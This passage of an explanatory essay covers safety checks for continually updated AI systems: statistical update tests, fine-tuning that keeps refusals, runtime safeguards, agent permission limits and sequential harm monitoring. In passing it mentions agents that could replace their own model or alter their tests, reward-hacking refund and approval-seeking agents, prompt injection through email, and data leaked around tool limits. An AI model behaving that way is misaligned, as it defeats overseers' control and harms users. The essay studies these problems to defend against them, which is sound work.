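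The guarantees can also take too long to become useful. The estimate of 1% extra risk over a million steps assumed that each patient is described by one number. With ten numbers per patient, the 2024 theorem's rates imply that the system would ask questions on about 72% of the million steps and that the extra risk would be about 50%, again leaving out constants. Getting the extra risk down to 1% would take about 10^42 steps, mainly because the system has to ask about every region of a ten-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest starting the agent with existing data so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking. A hospital has years of its doctors' decisions on file, but few of them will concern the unfamiliar patients for whom the alarm most needs advice.

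## How can an update be checked before it takes effect?

The hospital can train a new version of the alarm without installing it, test it on records not used in training, and keep the old version if the new one fails. But each test has some chance of passing a bad version, so the chance of installing at least one grows with the number of tests, and a hospital that releases weekly runs fifty-two a year.

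### A method that can refuse

Machine learning programs usually search for the model with the best score, and designers discourage bad behaviour by subtracting a penalty from that score. They then have to choose how heavy to make the penalty. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues showed how hard this is in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), using made-up data on job applicants. Keeping the average gap in prediction errors between two groups below 0.1 required a penalty weight of about 4.9, which they could find only by using far more data than a real employer would have.

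Their alternative lets the user state the limit directly. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. For the sepsis alarm, the procedure would be:

1. Define the harm as a number g that is above zero when a version is unacceptable. If the hospital tolerates missing 10% of septic patients, g is the miss rate minus 10%.
2. Split the records into two parts.
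3. Use the first part to find a candidate that performs well and looks likely to pass the test.
4. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on g that holds with, say, 95% confidence.
5. If the bound is zero or lower, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The split is necessary because the search picked the candidate for doing well on the first part, so its results there are too flattering. In symbols, the guarantee is

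Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns, and δ is the allowed chance of error, here 5%. "No solution found" counts as safe. In the hospital it means that last week's alarm stays in use, which is safe only if last week's alarm still works well enough.

One way to compute the bound in step 4 is Hoeffding's inequality. If each of n independent held-out cases has a harm score between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

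true average harm ≤ observed average harm + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points. To meet a 10% limit, a candidate could miss at most 6.1% of 1,000 held-out septic patients. The hospital would need more than three years to collect that many cases, and halving the margin would take four times as many.

Hoeffding's inequality holds however the scores are distributed, but its bound is loose when harms are rare. After 1,000 cases without a miss, its upper bound on the miss rate is still 3.9%, compared with 0.3% from the rule of three. Thomas and colleagues also use Student's t-test, which often gives a tighter bound but relies on averages roughly following a bell curve. They call algorithms that depend on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

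The 5% limits how often an unsafe candidate passes, not the share of accepted updates that are unsafe. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe and 5% of those pass, along with half of the 100 safe ones, the hospital would install 45 unsafe versions and 50 safe ones. A good test is therefore not much use if the training mostly produces bad candidates, and it can't repair them. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate a model trained by another method.

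### How well it worked

Thomas and colleagues first predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with approximately 95% probability. The researchers then predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Across 250 trials, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five. Two rival methods designed for fairness each violated at least one definition.

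The third experiment is closer to the hospital's problem. An algorithm adjusted the insulin dose that a simulated diabetic patient injects before meals, under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common. The standard method often proposed treatments that broke this constraint, even though its score penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

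These results are encouraging, but the patients were simulated and the constraint applied to an average over days, so a treatment could meet it and still cause one very dangerous night. Thomas and colleagues also say their framework does not deal with harms the user never considered. For example, if the hospital's constraint covers only missed cases, a version that sounds the alarm all night for a dying patient can pass.

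### When the mix of patients changes

The safety test assumes that the held-out records resemble the patients the new version will meet. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this assumption for cases where some groups become more or less common but nothing changes within each group. Its method, Shifty, weights each held-out case according to how common its group will be after release.

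Suppose the alarm misses 5% of septic patients under 75 and 15% of older ones. If half of the held-out patients are over 75, the overall miss rate is 10%. On a ward where 80% are over 75, it would be 13%, and Shifty would use that figure to test the candidate. If the hospital knows only that between 40% and 80% of patients will be over 75, Shifty uses the share in that range that gives the worst bound.

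Giguere and colleagues tested this on census data and on the Brazilian student records. Models from earlier methods sometimes broke their fairness limits after the shift, while Shifty's did not. Giguere and colleagues also report that Shifty rarely failed to return a model when it had a reasonable amount of data. How often it fails seems to depend on the task, because in the experiments in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), it returned no solution in up to five of ten runs at a given fairness limit.

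Reweighting also can't help with concept shift, such as the one caused by the new heart drug.

### Fifty-two chances to be wrong

Suppose something has gone wrong with the training and every weekly candidate is unsafe. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within a year is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%.

The hospital can fix this by dividing the 5% equally among the year's 52 tests, which allows each test about 0.1%. The chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes during the year is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the tests are not independent.

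This takes more data. With 1,000 cases per test, the Hoeffding margin grows from 3.9 to 5.9 percentage points, and restoring it to 3.9 takes about 2,300 cases. If the number of updates is unknown, the k-th test can use an allowance of δ/(k(k + 1)), because these allowances never add up to more than δ. The 52nd test would then need about 3,600 cases, and the 520th, ten years after the start, about 5,200. The number of cases grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance.

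A bigger difficulty is that each test needs fresh cases. Developers who reuse the same held-out records, and adjust the next candidate after seeing the results, gradually fit the alarm to those records. A year of weekly tests would require about 120,000 new septic patients, and the hospital sees 300. The hospital would have to release updates far less often, pool its records with other hospitals, or apply the bound to a more common event, such as false alarms.

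A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the total chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. They measured the benefits and drawbacks of sharing this allowance across all changes.

In one experiment, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method over 40 rounds in each of 2,000 runs. When the program adopted whatever looked better in eight quick trials, 76.5% of the runs included at least one harmful change. When it used statistical tests that shared a single error allowance, no run did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but this took 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing every change at a 5% significance level, without the shared allowance, also let through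 no harmful changes and needed fewer evaluations than the tests with it.

In four sets of simulated updates, the shared allowance reduced the proportion of runs with at least one useless or harmful change from between 3.35% and 3.95% to 0.2% or less. But final performance was worse in all four, because the stricter tests also rejected more good updates. Nearly all of the useless or harmful changes it prevented would have had no effect, so preventing them gained little.

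Whether to share the allowance therefore depends on how much damage one bad update can do. The case for sharing it is stronger in a hospital than in these simulations, though Wu and colleagues warn that their guarantee concerns average performance and does not limit rare, catastrophic losses. The guarantee also fails if the system can alter the test, the test data or the record of how much allowance it has used. An agent with permissions as broad as those of Irregular's maintenance agent might be able to alter all three.

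### Small losses that add up

Even a test that makes no errors can let a system get worse if it allows small losses. Hospitals often need a rule that allows them, because they want to accept updates that are much better in one respect and slightly worse in another. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines such rules, which a regulator could approve in advance so that a manufacturer could release updates without asking each time.

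In simulations by Feng and colleagues, an update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag) and made the other no more than 5 percentage points worse. One rule compared each candidate only with the version in use. The simulated manufacturer kept submitting versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. After 200 rounds, sensitivity had fallen from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a series of drugs, each accepted as nearly as good as the last, can end with a poor one.

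A stricter rule required each candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and made all the tests share one error allowance. Under this rule both measures stayed at about 78%. The allowance covered a moving window of 15 rounds, so the manufacturer got it back as old tests left the window. An allowance meant to last forever would leave less and less for each new test. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test is also capped, the system will almost certainly stop accepting updates eventually.

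Freezing a model also means missing improvements. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the manufacturer retrained a simple model as data accumulated. The original version's sensitivity stayed at 57.4%, while sensitivity under the strict rule rose to 95.2%. But the strict rule can be slow to approve improvements. When every candidate was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under the strict rule and 79.0% when the manufacturer released everything untested.

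The strict rule did badly when conditions changed. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept switching over time, it approved updates that looked good only at that moment, and ended at about 63% on both measures, whereas never updating would have ended at 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that this sort of test controls errors only if the data come from the same source throughout, but a hospital retrains its alarm mostly because the source has changed. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

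### Keeping a language model's refusals

All of these tests work better if the training produces fewer bad candidates. Training a language model further on a new task often weakens its refusals, as it did in the self-trained agents. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one.

Researchers first gave LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked suspicious. Then they trained it on mathematics problems, film reviews or computer code. After ordinary training on harmless mathematics problems, attacks succeeded on 66% of harmful requests, compared with 46.4% after code and 6.2% after film reviews.

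Alssum and colleagues tried six remedies from research on forgetting:

- DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning keep some of the old safety examples. DER also stores the safe model's original output scores for them and penalises any departure from those scores. A-GEM removes the part of each weight change that would undo the stored refusals. Refresh Learning replays the examples and adds a step that deliberately forgets unimportant details.
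- EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety. LwF keeps the model's internal response to the new data close to that of the safe model. Neither replays old examples.
- MagMax merges the weights from the safety training with those from the new task afterwards.

When the training data was harmless, the three methods that keep old examples kept the success rate of attacks below 2% on every task, though Refresh Learning lost 8 points of accuracy on film reviews. With EWC, attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time after training on mathematics, and the model scored only 8.5% on coding, compared with 20.7% after ordinary training.

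The researchers then replaced 10% or more of the new training data with harmful requests and answers. They also tested Lisa, an existing defence that uses safety examples during training. These are the results for mathematics:

| Training method | Attacks that succeed, clean data | 10% harmful data | 30% harmful data | Harmless requests refused (10% harmful data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
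| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 3.0% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 18.0% |

LwF looks like the best compromise at the 10% level, but at 20%, attacks against it succeeded 55.6% of the time. DER held up much better and needed few stored examples. With 50 instead of 250, its attack success rate at the 10% level rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Its main drawback is that it refused about one in seven harmless requests that looked suspicious.

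The models in this study had between 2 and 7 billion weights, and each learned only one new task after its safety training. The results therefore don't show whether DER would still work after fifty-two updates or in an agent that uses tools. Replaying examples also protects only the behaviour that someone thought to include.

None of these methods gives a guarantee, but any of them could supply better candidate updates for a safety test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian split and test to language models. Any bound from such a test covers only requests like those in the held-out data, and attackers can write different ones.

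### Which parts of a safety case survive

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence including test results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-stage process for building one, covering scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers usually repeat the whole process after retraining, because they may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model.

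*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, proposes repeating only the parts of the assurance process that the change affects. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep many layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the others.

Before release, engineers identify the conditions the safety case depends on and build monitors to detect changes in them. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adult voices needs a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor goes off, or when developers want to improve the model, people assess which parts of the safety case no longer hold. Sometimes they can restrict where the system operates instead of changing the model. Otherwise they retrain as little of the model as they can and redo the corresponding parts of the safety case.

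If the hospital extended its alarm to the children's ward, it would have to rewrite the scope, check the new records and diagnoses, and test the alarm on children. It could still use the evidence that staff had labelled the old adult records correctly. Picardi and colleagues suggest that the frozen parts of a model may not need new work either. This is less convincing, because a frozen layer computes the same numbers as before but the retrained layers may use them differently. The hospital should therefore repeat its tests on adults as well.

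The proposal is incomplete. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly re-examining a model that learns in increments, and that engineers have no guidance on when to collect more data and when to restrict the system's use. They consider only offline retraining, and the six-stage process is mainly for conventional models, not language models. Assessing each change also relies on human judgement. A hospital might manage that once a week, but Cursor would have to do it almost five times a day when it updates at its fastest.

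## Can a fixed safeguard contain a part that keeps learning?

Every new version of the hospital's alarm needs testing because patients depend on whatever it has just learned. Engineers can avoid some of this testing with a runtime safeguard, a separate and usually simple component that can block or replace the learning part's actions. If they can prove that the safeguard prevents a particular harm whatever the learning part does, the proof still applies after the next update, even in a product that updates every five hours. But the safeguard itself has to stay fixed, and the proof relies on a model of the surroundings that may be wrong.

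### Taking over in time

One standard design, the simplex architecture, has an advanced controller, a simple backup controller, and a switch that selects which one runs the system. The advanced controller may be a neural network that nobody can verify. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed the design for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for safely updating control software while a system is running.

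Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup only brakes as hard as it can. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 6 m/s², this is about 33 m.

The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 25 m from an obstacle, is no longer recoverable even though it has not hit anything yet.

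Because the switch checks only at intervals, it also needs a margin for how much can change between checks. If it checks ten times a second and the learned controller could be accelerating at 3 m/s², the car could cover 2 m before the next check and then need an extra metre to stop, so the switch should act at about 36 m. At each check, the backup takes over and stops the car unless the car will still be recoverable at the next one. This works for any learned controller within that acceleration limit, including one that an update has just made much worse.

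The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also relies on a less capable backup, for machines controlled by large general-purpose models.

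Engineers don't always have to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

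In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently after taking over, which is impractical for a car on a long journey. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) designed a version that can return control to the neural network and retrain it after it has proposed something unsafe. They applied it to a ground rover among obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. Retraining doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because the guarantee never depended on the network behaving well.

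### Forbidding unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a formal statement of what must never happen and a rough model of the surroundings. In their main example, a program learns to save energy by choosing when to fill a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must not overflow or run dry. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second when open, and each time it opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

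Before learning starts, an algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. It finds every state from which the surroundings could cause an overflow or an empty tank, whatever the controller does. The shield then forbids any action that could lead to such a state. Opening the valve at 94 litres could add 6 litres before the controller may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

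A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. With the second method, designers can give the unsafe choice the reward its replacement earned. The learner then has no incentive to avoid unsafe choices, so Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield must stay in place after training. This works while the shield is correct, but a system trained this way may depend on its shield all the time.

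In all the tests, which were run in simple simulations, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones. A shielded car learning to drive round a block never crashed, whereas an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield prevented every violation of two rules, including one to surface before the oxygen ran out, without changing the learner's performance. In one grid world, only one robot found the best route. Its shield let it rank three actions at a time and did not penalise it for corrected ones. Shielded robots that could suggest only one action, or that received penalties, stayed safe but settled on a worse route.

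These tests made the shield's job easier than it would be in practice. In Seaquest, the shield read the game's internal state directly, while the learner received only the screen image. A shield on a real submarine would depend on gauges that can fail.

Sometimes no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a slippery cliff where an agent can slide into lava. The shield there uses the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the lava, and the designer sets a threshold for blocking actions. The shield therefore guarantees only a limit on a probability.

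### Correcting an action as little as possible

Control barrier functions are better suited to quantities that change smoothly, such as speed. The designer chooses a function h of the system's state that is zero or more wherever the system is safe. For the car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, v²/(2a). In its simplest form, the rule for staying inside the safe set is

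rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the proof that, under some smoothness conditions, any controller that obeys the rule keeps the system inside the set. If a learned controller proposes an action that breaks the rule, a filter replaces it with the closest action that doesn't.

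If α is 0.5 per second, the rule requires no braking from the car at 20 m/s, with maximum braking of 6 m/s², until the obstacle is 73 m away. If the car is still doing 20 m/s at 60 m, it has to brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 33 m it has to brake at the full 6 m/s². At 60 m, the filter would leave a learned controller's braking of 3 m/s² unchanged, but would increase braking of 1 m/s² to 2 m/s².

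### A correct proof on an icy road

On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 100 m to stop. With a simplex switch that acts at 36 m, it would hit the obstacle at 16 m/s. The barrier filter starts to intervene at 73 m, but even with full braking from there, the car would hit at about 10 m/s. The proofs are correct, but they assume the car can brake at 6 m/s², which it can't do on ice.

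Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or modelling errors push a system out of its safe set, the rule drives it back in. This wouldn't help here, because once h is negative the rule requires more than 6 m/s² of braking.

If the designer assumes ice everywhere, a car whose sensors reach only 33 m ahead must stay below about 11.5 m/s, even on a dry road where 20 m/s would be safe. The car could instead estimate the grip while driving, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate, which may come from another learned component. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts barrier functions to uncertainty about the system's state, which should help where engineers can say how large the errors might be.

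The algorithm behind the water tank's shield counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to succeed in surroundings that match the model. If a leak drained the tank faster than the model allows, the shield would therefore permit every action from then on. Such a departure proves that the model is wrong, so designers could use it to trigger a warning.

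Learning can also make errors in the model more harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A driving program rewarded for speed would similarly tend to drive as close to obstacles as its safeguard permits, where a small error in estimating grip is most dangerous.

### The X-15 accident

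In 1967, an X-15 with a self-adjusting controller had a fatal accident. The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. One of the three aircraft had a control system called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain, meaning how strongly the control surfaces respond to a difference between the motion the pilot wants and the aircraft's actual motion. The gain must be higher in thin air than in thick air. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. The MH-96 flew 65 times, and NASA considered it better than the conventional system for flights out of the atmosphere.

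On 15 November 1967, a motor in experimental equipment caused an electrical disturbance during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, drifted off course without noticing, and the aircraft went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, Adams still had a good chance of pulling out and landing. But the MH-96 began to oscillate and did not reduce the gain as the air thickened. The control surfaces swung back and forth at their maximum speed, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

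The accident board concluded that Adams let the aircraft drift because of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, and that the MH-96 then caused the break-up. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, agree about the break-up but put more weight on the untested equipment and on ground controllers, who told Adams the flight looked good after he had reported malfunction lights. They add that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation. Adams was supposed to do this when changing to manual control, but evidently forgot.

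NASA's 1971 report also describes how the self-adjustment could fail. On two earlier flights, the aircraft had briefly become uncontrollable in roll. Large signals had overloaded the electronics and masked the small oscillation that the MH-96 used to detect excessive gain, so the gain went up when it should have gone down. The system's duplicate circuits and fail-safe monitors mainly protected against broken electronics, but here the electronics were working.

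The X-15 therefore had a fallback, but an overloaded pilot had to switch to it. An automatic switch might have saved the aircraft, although engineers would have struggled to design one. They knew nothing about how the X-15 behaved in a supersonic spin, so they couldn't have calculated which states a backup could recover from.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later simulated the accident by making one control surface 80% less effective. A modern adaptive controller recovered. Their conclusion that it would have made every X-15 flight safe goes too far, because their simulation of the original system did not reproduce the recovery from the spin, and their controller's guarantee covers only the kinds of fault they modelled.

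### Narrow limits for language agents

Safeguards for cars and aircraft use measurements such as distance and speed, and physics limits what can happen next. An agent that reads and writes text has no obvious equivalent of h. Emailing a patient's test results to the patient's surgeon is routine, but emailing them to a stranger with the same surname is a serious breach. A checker that could tell these apart in general would have to understand the message, so it would probably be another language model, and nobody can prove much about those. People also act on what the agent writes, and no existing model covers everything they might do, though some researchers hope to build one.

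Choosing the backup is also difficult. Stopping is safe for an agent drafting a letter, but perhaps not for one halfway through moving medical records to a new database. Handing over to a person, as in the methods that ask a mentor, works only if the person can answer in time.

Operators can still enforce narrower rules with an ordinary program that sits between the agent and its tools. Permissions are the simplest case. If Irregular's maintenance agent had not had permission to deploy a new model, it could have proposed replacing its own model but could not have replaced it.

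A spending cap limits how much money a business can lose when an agent learns the wrong thing. Shao and colleagues' simulated customer-service agent learned that refunds earn high ratings. If a separate program blocks refunds beyond $1,000 a day, the business can lose at most that much a day in refunds. The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, because twenty copies with separate caps could pay out $20,000 a day.

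Rules about sequences of actions can work like the rule about the water valve. For example, once an agent has opened a patient's record, the program could block messages to outside addresses for the rest of the session. Instructions hidden in an email then couldn't make the agent send the record out that way. The rule would also block proper referrals to other hospitals, so someone would have to approve those. A rule that ends with the session is too weak for an agent with lasting memory, which could save details from the record and send them the next day.

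Operators can also restrict an agent to actions that they can undo, such as saving drafts instead of sending messages, or moving files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. If every permitted action were truly reversible, the agent could not cause a catastrophe, which is by definition harm that cannot be undone. But reversing an action on a computer may not reverse its effects elsewhere. If an agent changes a recorded dose, the hospital can restore the old figure, but a nurse may already have given the new dose.

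All these limits work only if the agent cannot alter or bypass the program that enforces them. An agent that writes its own tools may find a way around them that nobody listed, such as putting private data into the address of a web page it requests. Limits on tools also don't restrict what an agent tells people. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval could encourage drug use with only permission to reply.

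## How is harm tracked and held down while the system runs?

A runtime safeguard blocks only the actions its designers thought to forbid. Other harms will get through, and the operator has to notice when they become more common. Certifying the system beforehand doesn't remove this need, because a finite assessment still leaves risk from an adversary who adapts afterwards, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves.

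The operator also has to decide how many harms are too many. A hospital that reacts to every bad week will keep withdrawing a good sepsis alarm, but more patients will come to harm if it waits for certainty.

### Why repeated checks give false warnings

Suppose the hospital reviews the record of every septic patient and counts a harm if the alarm stayed silent and the patient suffered lasting organ damage. It tolerates harm to 1% of these patients. Each Monday, a safety officer adds the latest patients to the total and runs an ordinary significance test, which has a 5% chance of giving a warning when nothing is wrong.

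That 5% applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance. The recorded harm rate goes up and down by chance, and an officer who tests every week will react to the unluckiest point it reaches. With 50 equally spaced tests of a growing total, a standard two-sided test has about a 32% chance of giving at least one false warning. The chance approaches 100% if the testing never stops. (Tests on separate data would give false warnings even more often, but here each week's total mostly repeats the last.)

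In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard method that was meant to limit the chance of a false warning to 10%. It stayed within the limit when they checked once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, but soon exceeded it when they checked continuously. Dividing the allowed chance of error among all the checks, as a hospital can do with its tests before an update, controls false warnings but makes the monitor slower to detect real harm, because it ignores how much the checks overlap.

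### A test that can run forever

An anytime-valid test keeps its limit on false warnings however often anyone looks at the result. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build one from a series of bets. Let z be 1 if the latest patient came to harm and 0 otherwise, let ε be the tolerated harm rate, and let λ be the size of the bet. Then

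new score = old score × (1 + λ(z − ε)).

The score starts at 1. With ε = 1% and λ = 4, each harmed patient multiplies it by 4.96 and each unharmed patient by 0.96. If the true harm rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4.96 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, so the score stays at 1 on average. If the true harm rate is lower, the score falls on average.

The hospital issues a warning when the score reaches 20. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays fair or losing games, and stops at $20. On average the gambler can't end up with more than $1, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The chance of a false warning is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs. Two harms among the first seven patients trigger a warning, as do three among the first 47 or four among the first 87.

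If an update raises the true harm rate to 5%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of

0.05 ln 4.96 + 0.95 ln 0.96 ≈ 0.041

per patient. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the warning comes after roughly 73 patients, three or four of whom have come to harm. This estimate is slightly too low, because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. The exact average is about 86 patients, although half of all warnings come within about 65.

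At six septic patients a week, it takes about twelve weeks to see 73. The harm done in that time counts as residual harm, even though the monitor worked as designed.

### What delays a warning

Smaller increases in harm take much longer to detect. If the true rate is 2%, twice the tolerated rate, a bet of 4 is too large and the score tends to shrink. A bet of 1 suits this rate better, but the warning would still take about 765 patients, or two and a half years. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay is longer when a change increases harm by less.

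Nobody knows the new rate in advance, so Timans and colleagues recalculate the bet as the evidence comes in. The limit on false warnings still holds as long as each bet depends only on earlier cases, even if patients aren't independent or the population changes. The hospital can therefore run one test across all its weekly versions without resetting the count each Sunday.

But the test reacts more slowly after a long good record. After a year with 300 septic patients and no harm, a score with a constant bet of 4 would have fallen to about 0.000005. If the harm rate then rose to 5%, the warning would come only after about 370 more patients, about 18 of whom would be harmed. Timans and colleagues also find that their test is slower to detect changes that come late. They can speed it up by discarding old cases, but this causes more false warnings.

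Another remedy, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, is to start a fresh test with every new patient and act as soon as any test reaches the threshold. This weakens the guarantee. With a threshold of 20, the average time to a false warning is guaranteed only to be at least 20 patients, or just over three weeks. To raise that minimum to ten years, the hospital would need a threshold of 3,000. A rise to 5% would then take about 194 patients to detect, which is still only about half as long as it would take without restarts after a good year.

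Timans and colleagues tried their betting test on a program that classifies buildings and land use in satellite images. They trained the program on 11 years of images and monitored it on the next five, as land use changed. A simple running average of the errors gave some warnings too early. Among the methods that limited false warnings, the betting test gave warnings with the shortest delays.

None of these tests can certify that a system is safe. They limit the chance of a warning when harm is at or below the tolerated rate, so the absence of a warning may mean only that the evidence is still too weak to trigger one.

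### Monitoring with few confirmed outcomes

Podkopaev and Ramdas started this line of work because most monitors looked for any change in the data, and many changes are harmless. Their method computes an upper bound on the error rate before release and an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error rate since release. It gives a warning when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

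In one experiment, researchers distorted images of handwritten digits before passing them to a program trained on clean ones. Shifting the digits sideways, which looks trivial to a person, was the only distortion that consistently and seriously reduced the program's accuracy. In another experiment, they added three strengths of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. A monitor that reacted to every visible change would have given unnecessary warnings for the other distortions and the thinner fog.

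Averaging over the whole period since release can hide a recent problem. If a system makes errors on 10% of its first 500 cases and 20% of later cases, its average error rate doesn't reach 15% until case 1,000. Timans and colleagues therefore test the current rate.

All these methods need labels, meaning confirmed outcomes. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out that labels come late in medical diagnosis and credit scoring, where the model predicts a future event. They train a second model to estimate where the deployed model is likely to be wrong, then monitor the share of cases with a high estimated error. The estimates can be poor, as long as they rank most high-error cases above most low-error ones.

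Across more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four data sets, this method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its warnings were false. A simpler version that monitored the average estimated error detected 67%, and 41% of its warnings were false. Harmful shifts were harder to detect in real data. For models trained on census data from one US state and used in other states and later years, the first method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, though only about 2% of its warnings were false.

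The limit on false warnings depends on the second model wrongly flagging good predictions no more often than it did before release, which the hospital can't check without labels. The method can also miss harm that leaves the charts looking normal, as with the unrecorded heart drug.

A small number of labels removes the need for that assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most of the cases and use a few true labels to correct its mistakes. For the hospital, this could mean that a language model reads all the discharge notes while staff check a random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is

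harm rate = model's rate on unchecked notes + (staff's rate − model's rate on checked notes).

If the model flags harm in 2% of the unchecked notes, and in the checked notes it flags 2.5% where staff find 4%, the estimate is 2% plus the 1.5-point difference, or 3.5%. This estimate is right on average however bad the model is, though a bad model makes it less precise. The checked notes have to be a random sample, because checking only the patients whose families complained would bias the correction.

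Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, adding more and more noise to the images. At each step they had one true label and 15 unlabelled images. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor gave a warning at about step 760, while one that used only the true labels gave a warning at about step 800 and one without labels never did.

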